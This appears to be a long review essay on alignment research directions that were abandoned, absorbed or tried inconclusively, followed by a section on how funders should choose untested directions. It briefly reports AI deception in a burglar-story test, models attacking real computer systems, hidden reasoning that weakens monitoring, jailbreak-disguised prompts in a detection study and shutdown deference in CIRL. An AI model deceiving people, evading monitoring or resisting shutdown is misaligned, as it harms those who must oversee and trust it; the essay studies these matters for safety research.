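Best-of-n sampling is more closely related to the quantilizer. Developers draw n answers from a model and use the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if the model has drawn it, so its probability is at most n times what it would be in a single draw. With n = 100, this is the same bound the quantilizer had.

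The central idea has therefore been absorbed, though not through the KL penalty. Work on quantilizers themselves faded for practical reasons. The method needs a base distribution that is safe but still contains useful actions, which nobody had in 2015, and Taylor left MIRI in 2017. Language models trained on human text are now a plausible candidate for that distribution. But agents may take thousands of steps per task, and at a rate of one disaster per 10,000 steps, a 1,000-step task has up to a 10% chance of disaster. It is unclear whether the guarantee is still useful for such agents.

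### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers write down a reward and the system maximizes it, even if it contains mistakes. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a robot share the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to work out the reward from what the person does, and the person has a reason to teach the robot.

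The attraction for safety is that an uncertain robot has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Proposing the action and letting the person veto it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks it whenever it would do harm.

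The advantage depends on the person's judgment. If the person judges wrongly 40% of the time, proposing the action is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, so the robot gains nothing by asking.

Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that wrong assumptions built into the robot can also remove the advantage. The robot can become confident in the wrong answer and stop deferring if the designers left the true reward out of the set it considers, or gave it a wrong model of how people choose. Even people who think CIRL is basically the right idea accept that this is hard to fix.

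Researchers moved away from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) mainly because a simpler method worked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. RLHF scaled to ChatGPT, while early CIRL programs could handle only toy problems because the person and the robot each had to reason about the other. But RLHF leaves out CIRL's central idea, which is that a model uncertain about the reward has a reason to defer to people. RLHF usually trains the model to maximize the learned reward as if it were correct.

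Work on CIRL has continued on a small scale. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft. The task had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and people needed fewer actions of their own when they used the assistant. This largely answers the old complaint that CIRL can't scale beyond toy problems. It doesn't address Carey's objection, because the designers of a building game can list the possible goals. Other methods have overtaken CIRL as a way to train models, and tests of its safety claim have been inconclusive.

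### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had far more support than either of these. A language model represents each token internally as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers hoped to find concepts in these activations, but individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

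An SAE is a second network meant to undo this. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called latents, and rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. Researchers hoped each latent would represent one concept, without anyone having to label examples. After early successes in 2023, tens of millions of dollars went into the field, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

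In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs were useful for detecting prompts in which a user wants to do harm:

1. They collected 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for checking the result on similar material, and 3,850 from different sources.
2. They disguised many of them. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's refusals. They turned other alarming prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.
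3. They kept some disguises out of training, so that the third set would contain unfamiliar ones.
4. They trained a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the raw activations, on one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They compared it with probes that could use only one or a few SAE latents.

The score was the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite, because it expected a probe built from a few meaningful concepts to ignore coincidences in the training data.

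The team took some care to test SAEs fairly. It suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chats, which closed about half the gap. It also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes lost only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAEs were discarding information that the task needed.

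One part of the design favored the baseline, a linear probe. The latents had revealed flaws in the data, such as questions appearing only in harmless prompts, and the team fixed these before training the probe. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect question marks.

One reader raised a more basic objection. A linear probe trained on labeled examples is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined, whereas SAEs are supposed to reveal the concepts that the model uses. If the model's version of "harmful intent" differs slightly from the benchmark's, an SAE could capture the model's version correctly and still score worse than the probe. The reader suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse. Another reply described a task that seems to suit SAEs better, removing a known bias from a classifier when no data isolates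 the bias, but conceded that a simple method of deleting words also did well.

Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should win their test, which makes the test weaker evidence about SAEs in general. They also say that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much. They changed course because other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covered many more datasets and found that adding SAEs to simple methods did not consistently beat the simple methods alone. The two probing studies share authors, so they are not fully independent.

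*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports what amounts to a positive control. On artificial data with known features, SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. This result is harder to explain away than the probing results, because the data was known to contain the features the SAEs missed.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes "significant tactical errors" in the DeepMind team's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024, the team tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer latents, without knowing how accurate an SAE had to be before it was useful. It later concluded that it had been measuring the wrong thing. The team cut back its SAE work because SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment, though it still considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to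 look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favors work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Both reasons concern urgency and would apply even if full understanding were achievable. But Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, which is evidence about the research direction itself.

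A newer tool uses part of the SAE idea. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Like an SAE, this method rebuilds the activation from something people can read, but it uses a paragraph instead of a short list of latents. AI agents with this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Researchers still use SAEs, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new version from June.

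A more radical possibility is that SAEs were solving the wrong problem. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. In the image model where they first saw the problem, almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of them are easy to interpret. In 2023, Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now says that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

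If he is right, the field dropped the older method of studying neurons directly because of weak tools and a flawed test model, then spent years on a substitute. But thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the early and recent figures for language models aren't directly comparable, so some of the rise may come from a looser standard. Neel Nanda of DeepMind also doubts that understanding most of what each neuron does will give a complete picture, since neurons may mean something different in combination.

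Tests have refuted the narrow claim that current SAEs make better detectors than linear probes when labeled examples exist. There is also strong evidence against the claim that current SAEs recover a model's true concepts. Neither result covers exploratory uses, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reasonably argues that future SAEs might succeed where current ones fail.

### MIRI's theoretical work

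For most of its history, MIRI tried to work out the theory of alignment before anyone built a dangerous system. Its main program, agent foundations, covered basic questions about reasoning and choice: how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove, how it should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it should reason about another program whose code it can read. The best-known result, logical induction, answered the first question in 2016 with an algorithm that becomes consistent in the long run but needs far too much computation to use.

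MIRI has given two reasons for stopping. In 2017 it started a separate set of research directions, which it mostly kept secret. At the end of 2020 it said that these had made limited progress and that it was reconsidering its strategy. In January 2024 it said that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and that it would prioritize policy and public communication. The agent foundations team left later that year to continue independently.

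The 2020 statement is evidence about the secret research, but outsiders can't tell how strong that evidence is because they don't know what MIRI tried. The 2024 statement is mostly about time. A theory that needs 30 more years is useless to someone who expects superhuman AI in five, but it may still be correct.

People disagree about whether such a theory exists. Skeptics think intelligence is too messy for laws as compact as Newton's. Defenders answer that physics and biology also looked messy until somebody found the right theory, and that very few people have tried to find one for intelligence. That reply explains why MIRI's failure was weak evidence against such a theory, but it gives no reason to expect success, since some subjects really are messy. One early contributor to agent foundations values it as mathematics but doubts that it has much to do with the AI systems companies now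 build.

Agent foundations belongs under "tried inconclusively". It is the kind of work that theorem-proving AI could speed up most, although much of the difficulty has been deciding which theorems would matter.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use large amounts of compute to run many copies of it.

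OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, about ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. So a dispute over resources and priorities ended the team before anyone had run the trial that OpenAI announced.

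The team did publish one substantial attempt. People will eventually have to supervise models that know more than they do, so in 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues tested an analogous situation. They trained a small model on a task and used its flawed answers to train a much larger one. They then measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered. Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 84% when trained on the small model's answers. The large model has then recovered (84 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 80% of the gap.

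Researchers trained GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap when they added a training term that encouraged it to favor its own confident answers, and about half or less without that term. On the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, models usually recovered no more than about 20%.

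The analogy is also imperfect, as the researchers pointed out. A future model may be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating GPT-2's. GPT-4 had also read human text about all these subjects, so the knowledge its supervisor lacked was already there to bring out. No such text will exist for superhuman abilities.

Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks and said that his new team would work on weak-to-strong generalization and on automating alignment research, so both directions continued after his old team ended. Weak-to-strong generalization has been tried, with inconclusive results, and the old team's collapse is not evidence against it.

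### Trying neglected approaches on purpose

AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research group, devotes its whole alignment program to neglected ideas. It says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem in time, and that talent and money are concentrated on a handful of agendas. It therefore takes "many shots on goal", giving researchers engineers, management and compute so that they can quickly find out which ideas have merit.

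Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* puts the staff of AE Studio's program at about 15 full-time equivalents. According to its summary, AE Studio looks for ideas with a "negative alignment tax", meaning they make a model both safer and more capable, which gives developers a commercial reason to adopt them.

The argument for trying many ideas is partly arithmetic. If 20 independent ideas each have a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. But a quick trial may miss an idea that works. If each trial has a 20% chance of detecting a working idea, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − 0.994²⁰, or 11%. Researchers' doubts about current methods don't raise the 3%, since the alternatives could be worse. AE Studio's researchers accept that some approaches are neglected for good reason.

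The group's best-known result concerns self-other overlap. Neuroscientists have found that people's brains respond similarly when they think about themselves and about others, and that the similarity tends to be greater in unusually altruistic people. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio reasoned that deception requires a model to represent itself and its target differently. They trained language models to have similar activations for pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were about the model or somebody else.

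The main test was a story in which a burglar named Bob asks which of two rooms to search, one with something valuable in it and the other with something cheap. The researchers counted the model's answer as deception if it sent Bob to the cheap item.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.3% |
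| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

General ability hardly changed. These are large effects for a method that needs few resources, and they justify a bigger trial. But the story is a poor test of honesty, because the honest answer helps a burglar, and many people would lie to him too. The honest answer is also the room the model would choose if it were the burglar, Bob, so a model that had only become worse at telling itself from Bob would get the same score as one that had become more honest. The figures also compare each model only with its earlier version. A harder baseline would be the same model trained directly on honest answers to similar questions. None of the three models was hiding a plan of its own, the kind of deception that worries alignment researchers most.

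### Whether the field works on what is easy

AE Studio complains that the field explores too few ideas, while Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues more harshly that it explores the wrong ones. He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. Suppose Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, such as extracting a model's knowledge of a situation when its sensors could be giving false readings. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on something easier, gets results and receives another grant. The field can fill up with people like Bob without anyone making a mistake. Wentworth adds that newcomers who begin to see a hard problem tend to shy away from it and find reasons to work on a simpler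 one. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and let them form a largely separate community.

Critics replied that choosing tractable problems is often just good prioritization and that most work in any field is poor. They also said Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in a leading training program. One critic called the essay armchair psychology about people who disagree with Wentworth. A more sympathetic reviewer found the flinching model insightful but thought researchers with good taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the whole problem.

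DeepMind's change of direction led to a similar argument. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that everyone seemed to have given up on solving alignment. Another replied that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on easy problems instead of the right ones, so his essay can't establish this. His selection model is also consistent with the easy problems being the right ones, as he says. The five cases give his claim some support. SAE researchers had a number they could improve every month, and they kept improving it long after they should have asked what it meant. MIRI had nothing comparable to show and dropped its approach.

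This kind of selection is another reason not to read much into a low headcount, and short deadlines can make the selection stronger. DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and drops it if nothing suggests that it is. That is sensible for experiments on existing models, and the team allows more time where results take longer. A two-week trial of something like agent foundations would be very unlikely to show promise even if the approach were sound.

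### The verdicts

| Case | Verdict | Why work stopped or shrank | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizers | Absorbed, into best-of-n sampling more than the KL penalty | No usable base distribution in 2015, and their inventor left MIRI | Whether the guarantee is useful for agents that take thousands of steps |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Overtaken by RLHF | RLHF was simpler and scaled sooner | Whether a system still defers when its model of people is wrong |
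| Sparse autoencoders | Refuted within a stated scope: current versions don't beat linear probes at detecting labeled concepts | Repeated poor results against simple baselines, and more urgent safety work | How useful they are for exploration, and whether better versions could recover true concepts |
| MIRI's agent foundations | Tried inconclusively | MIRI expected to run out of time | Whether a compact theory of intelligent agents exists |
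| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Weak-to-strong generalization tried inconclusively; the promised large trial untried | Its leaders left after disputes over compute and priorities | Whether the method works when the student knows things no human has written down |

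## Deciding which untested directions to pursue at scale

"Untried" and "tried inconclusively" describe the evidence about a direction, but that evidence alone doesn't settle whether a funder with a large budget should pay for another attempt. A direction that will probably fail can be worth funding if a trial is cheap and success would be worth a lot. Funding may be less useful for a direction that certainly works, because there may be little left to discover.

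### Believing a direction and pursuing it

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it whether or not one believes it. Philosophers now call a theory "pursuitworthy" if it deserves that work.

Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, explains why science needs to distinguish theories worth pursuing from theories worth accepting. A new theory has nearly always been tested less than its established rival, so if scientists worked only on theories they had good reason to accept, no new theory could catch up. When John Dalton proposed his atomic theory, the leading account of chemical reactions had a century of support and Dalton's had serious problems. But his theory predicted that elements combine in fixed ratios, which gave chemists a great deal to measure. Successful work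 can also leave little to pursue. David Hilbert's work on invariants, a topic in algebra, ended the research program by solving a long-standing problem.

Laudan's test was to pursue whichever direction is solving problems fastest. A new idea can't pass it because it has no record. The result also depends on the period considered. Particle physicists have found no conclusive sign of a new particle since the Higgs boson in 2012, but their record over the past century is excellent.

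Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, add that a direction may progress slowly only because few people work on it. Einstein's general relativity advanced quickly at first, stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, and then revived. By Laudan's test, it wasn't worth pursuing in 1940. The same caution applies to AI, where language models are improving faster than their rivals but also receive far more money.

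Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh what a direction could add to knowledge against the time, effort and equipment it would need. In their "virtue-economic" account, the benefits are the qualities the finished theory can be expected to have, such as fitting the evidence, explaining many things at once and leading to further research. Simple or familiar ideas usually need fewer resources. Competent, impartial judges weigh the benefits against the resources and must treat similar cases alike. The account has no common unit for the two, so two careful judges can disagree without either being mistaken, which makes it more useful as a checklist than as a decision rule.

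Fischer also points out that a theory is less worth pursuing if nobody can afford to test it. To reach the energies at which gravity should matter to particles, physicists would need a collider about a tenth as large as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The Large Hadron Collider was a much better investment, because either finding or excluding the Higgs boson would have taught physicists a lot. An AI trial with high statistical power is attractive for the same reason, since researchers would learn a lot from either a positive or a negative result.

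### Weitzman's rule

For a simplified version of the funder's problem, there is an exact answer. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined someone facing several closed boxes, each with an unknown payoff inside and a fee for opening it. The person can open boxes one at a time, stop at any point and keep only the best payoff found. Weitzman proved that the best strategy is to give each box a number, z, that solves this equation:

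cost = E[max(payoff − z, 0)]

E is the average over everything the box might contain. The value z is the sure payoff that would leave someone indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. The searcher should next open the box with the highest z, and stop when the best payoff found so far exceeds the z of every unopened box.

Many research trials either succeed or produce nothing. If a trial has cost c, success is worth R and the probability of success is p, the equation becomes c = p(R − z), so z = R − c/p. Here are two invented options:

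| | Familiar option | Neglected option |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if it succeeds | 100 | 1,000 |
| Probability that the trial succeeds | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Cost of the trial | 5 | 5 |
| Expected gain if it is the only one tried | 45 | 15 |
| z | 90 | 750 |

The funder should try the neglected option first, although on its own it is worth only a third as much. If it succeeds, there is no need to try the familiar option, whereas the neglected option would still be worth trying after the familiar one succeeded. A 2% chance of replacing a result worth 100 with one worth 1,000 is worth 18 and costs only 5.

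In this example, trying the neglected option even if the familiar one works matters much more than trying it first. Trying it first gives an expected gain of 59.1, and trying it second gives 59.0. The difference is the cost of the familiar trial, which the funder saves in the 2% of cases where the neglected option works. The expected gain falls to 52.5 if the funder tries the neglected option only after the familiar one fails, and to 45 if they never try it.

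Order matters more in Weitzman's example, in which a company is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The safer technology costs 15 to develop and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. The riskier one costs 20 and has a 0.2 probability of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, leave out interest and get z values of 70 for the safer technology and 140 for the riskier one. Starting with the riskier technology gives an expected gain of 78, compared with 75 for starting with the safer one. The safer technology's guaranteed saving of 55 doesn't affect its z, because payoffs below z drop out of the equation.

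In this formula, p is the probability that the trial succeeds, which is lower than the probability that the direction can work. If a direction has a 10% chance of working and the trial has a power of 0.2, p is 0.02. Earlier failures reduce the chance that the direction works, by the updating rule, and a poor design reduces the trial's power.

With a payoff of 1,000 and a cost of 5, a trial isn't worth running if its chance of success is below 0.5%. Above about 0.55%, the neglected option ranks ahead of the familiar one. Hardly anyone can tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, so the ranking may depend on a guess, and an enthusiast can also raise the neglected option's rank by imagining a larger payoff. According to Fischer, the philosopher Jamie Shaw cites evidence that reviewers' scores predict research outcomes with some success up to five years ahead, but not beyond that. Weitzman offers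 his rule as a rough planning guide. Its main use may be to make advocates state a payoff, a probability and a cost before the trial begins, so that others can check these estimates afterwards.

The payoff should also be net of the cost of turning a successful trial into something useful. If scaling up the neglected option costs 400, its payoff falls to 600 and its z to 350. If it costs 900, because the method needs a new kind of chip, the payoff falls to 100 and z to −150. The trial would then need at least a 5% chance of success to be worth its cost of 5.

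### Small trials before large ones

A full-size trial is often too expensive for a long shot. If the neglected option's trial costs 50 instead of 5, the option needs at least a 5% chance of success to be worth trying, but it has only 2%. Running a pilot first can make it worth trying, because the searcher can quit before paying for the full trial. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a version of Weitzman's rule still holds when a trial has several stages and the searcher can quit after any of them. Each option gets a new z at each stage, and the searcher always continues with the option that has the highest z.

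Suppose a pilot costs 1, and 5% of directions that can't work pass it anyway. The full trial costs 50 and always gives the right answer. The value of the plan then depends heavily on the pilot's power:

| Pilot | Chance of passing | Chance that the direction works after a pass | Chance that it works after a failure | z of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | Below 0 |
| Power of 0.8 | 6.5% | 25% | 0.4% | 734 |
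| Power of 0.2 | 5.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 88 |

A good pilot puts the neglected option back at the top of the list, but a weak one leaves it just behind the familiar option's 90, because the weak pilot misses four out of five directions that would have worked.

When a direction fails the weak pilot, confidence in it falls only from 2% to 1.7%. The funder is still right to stop, because a full trial is worth its cost of 50 only if the direction has at least a 5% chance of working. Fischer describes the same situation in experimental science, where researchers may end an inquiry before reaching a conclusion because more work would cost too much. It is accurate to record that the direction wasn't worth a full trial at that price. Recording it as "failed" could discourage people from reconsidering it when the price drops.

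Making trials cheaper helps long shots most. If trials cost a tenth as much, the familiar option's z rises only from 90 to 99. The z of an option with a payoff of 1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success rises from −4,000 to 500, so an option that was not worth trying becomes the one to try first.

AI may be lowering the cost of trials. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That figure measures a share of the work, so it doesn't show how much cheaper a trial has become. Savings on labor also don't reduce the cost of compute. If compute is half the cost of a trial, free labor only halves the total. And a cheap trial by an agent that gives up at the first bug has little power, which would cancel much of the gain.

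### Delays, parallel work and related options

Weitzman's boxes can also take time to open. The equation then becomes:

cost = β · E[max(payoff − z, 0)] − (1 − β) · z

Here β is the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives after the delay. At 10% interest a year, a two-year trial has a β of 1/1.1², or 0.83. That cuts the neglected option's z from 750 to about 61, so the familiar option now goes first if its trial is quick.

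The delay is so damaging because this searcher opens one box at a time and can't collect any payoff until the search is over. A large company can sell a language model while a separate team spends two years on something else, so a slow trial doesn't delay the income from the model. Weitzman admits that the rule leaves out parallel work, and that it can also go wrong if a project earns money during the search. In that case it may be best to begin with something cheap and safe that pays for the rest. For large budgets, this is a reason to run long shots alongside the main product.

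The rule has other limits that matter for research:

- It assumes that the funder can open as many boxes as seem worthwhile. If the budget covers only one trial, the familiar option is better, by 45 to 15.
- It assumes that the options are independent. Two directions that both rely on learning from video will tend to succeed or fail together, so a trial of one is also evidence about the other. Weitzman thinks this is a reason to try such an option earlier, but couldn't find a simple rule for it. Beyhaghi and Cai report that even finding a nearly optimal strategy for related options can be beyond any practical amount of computation.
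- It assumes that only the best result is useful. If two methods work well together, both payoffs count, and each trial is worth running if its own expected gain exceeds its cost.

Splitting a budget can also make every trial too small. If ten independent directions each have a 5% chance of working, one large trial with a power of 0.8 has a 4% chance of finding a success. Spending the same money on ten small trials, one per direction, gives a 2.5% chance if each has a power of 0.05, and a 9.6% chance if each has a power of 0.2. Whether to spread the money therefore depends on the power of a small trial, which is different for each direction. MiniMax's small runs, for example, didn't reveal the weakness of its linear hybrid.

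### Why a field might keep rival ideas alive

Weitzman's searcher works alone. In a research community, people also learn from each other's results, and they can all abandon a good idea at once. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, studied this danger with a computer model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe how a simple version works, using doctors who choose between two drugs:

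1. The old drug is known to work half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and prescribes whichever drug seems better, 1,000 times per round.
3. Doctors see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their confidence by Bayes' theorem.
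4. If every doctor returns to the old drug, nobody collects any more data on the new one, and the community is stuck with the worse treatment.

The difference is so small that a doctor who gives the new drug to 1,000 patients will see fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. If everybody sees every result, the whole community can give up after one unlucky run. In a sparse network, where doctors hear only from a few neighbors, some of them keep using the new drug long enough for its advantage to show.

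Zollman found that limiting the information researchers receive preserves this variety, and so does giving them extreme starting beliefs that are hard to shift. When both are done together, the researchers never agree. The variety is useful only if it is temporary, because the community eventually has to settle on the better option.

Zollman's historical example was the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. Researchers concentrated on stomach acid for the next three decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a spiral bacterium causes most ulcers. Palmer's method was unsuitable for detecting bacteria of that shape, so his study was very unlikely to find them even if they were present. On Zollman's account, the study was also too widely read, which led everyone to abandon the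 bacterial hypothesis at the same time.

The dates don't support that story. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid" appeared in 145. Researchers had largely dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer published, just as two of the three American neural network groups had left the field before *Perceptrons* came out. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't repeat their results. Surgeons were also treating ulcers successfully by cutting the nerve that controls acid. The search covered only English-language papers in one database, but it is much better evidence than the recollections behind the usual account.

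The model's main result is also fragile. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with different numbers, restricting communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data and nearly equal options. With ten researchers, the advantage of a sparse network fell below 2 percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between the options, a fully connected community found the better option in 99.12% of runs and a sparse one in 100%, but the connected community took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the sparse one.

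Research on the largest AI models partly fits that description, since only a few companies can run full-size trials and each runs very few. It fits less well if a rival direction is much better or worse than the current one, because a large difference is easy to detect. Even where the problem is hard, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than hiding data. Some researchers can keep testing the less popular option, and the community can demand more evidence before it drops anything. Zollman's broader claim that a community does better if it keeps different views for a while held in all the models they discuss. For AI, this supports publishing failures while still funding a few groups to continue the work.

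Sharing results may not be enough to produce agreement. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated two groups of scientists choosing between a wrong theory of combustion and the right one. One group could observe only how much gas a burning substance took up, which both theories predicted equally well. The other could observe only its change in weight, on which the theories disagreed. When the groups exchanged their estimates of what each theory predicted, they still preferred opposite theories. When they also exchanged how strongly the evidence favored each theory, both chose the right one. The simulation is simple and one theory was correct by design, but it resembles a dispute in which one side looks at results from language benchmarks and the other at results from robots.

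### The case for alternatives to large language models

That dispute now involves billions of dollars. In June 2024, François Chollet, who designed the ARC series of reasoning tests, argued on Patel's podcast that language models mostly reuse patterns from their training and adapt poorly to new problems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." That November, Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

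Their best shared argument is that AI needs far more experience than people do to learn the same skill. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, gives driving as an example. A learner in Florida had to log 50 supervised hours before qualifying for a license, while the system that drives Waymo's cars has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair, since the learner had already spent years seeing and moving. Waymo's system also isn't a language model, so the example isn't specific to those models. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people learn in some way that current methods don't capture.

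The critics propose different remedies. LeCun favors world models, which learn how actions lead to consequences. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed summary of what will happen next instead of every detail. For a video of a tree in the wind, it would predict that the branches will sway, but not where each leaf will be. An AI agent could use such a model to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. Other researchers are pursuing reinforcement learning from an agent's own experience, with no human examples. Chollet's company, Ndea, combines neural networks with a search for short programs that solve a problem.

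LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised just over $1 billion from investors in March 2026. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, though it has said little about its methods. These amounts are small compared with spending on language models, but they are large enough that lack of money would not be a good explanation if the companies achieved nothing. The funding doesn't show that the ideas are right, since an investor can reasonably fund a long shot without believing it will work.

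The clearest early result for JEPA came in June 2025, before AMI Labs existed, when Meta released V-JEPA 2. The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it could pick up and move unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. This supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn to act from little direct experience, although V-JEPA 2 needed a great deal of video first. The tasks were short, and planning with world models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks, according to Transformer. Google DeepMind and other large companies are also building world models, so the direction is no longer neglected.

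### The case for concentration

People who favor spending most of the money on language models reply that scaling keeps working. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and describes the opposing view as a hunch that such a crude method couldn't produce superintelligence. The Bitter Lesson also offers a historical argument for their position.

Chollet's own test provides some of their best recent evidence. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

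Chollet's 2024 description of language models therefore doesn't fit the systems of late 2026. The result is weaker evidence against LeCun and Sutskever, who doubted that scaling alone would be enough. Developers now train leading models with both text prediction and a lot of reinforcement learning, so the dominant approach may already include part of what the critics wanted. The score also doesn't settle the argument about experience, because it measures what a model can do after an enormous amount of training.

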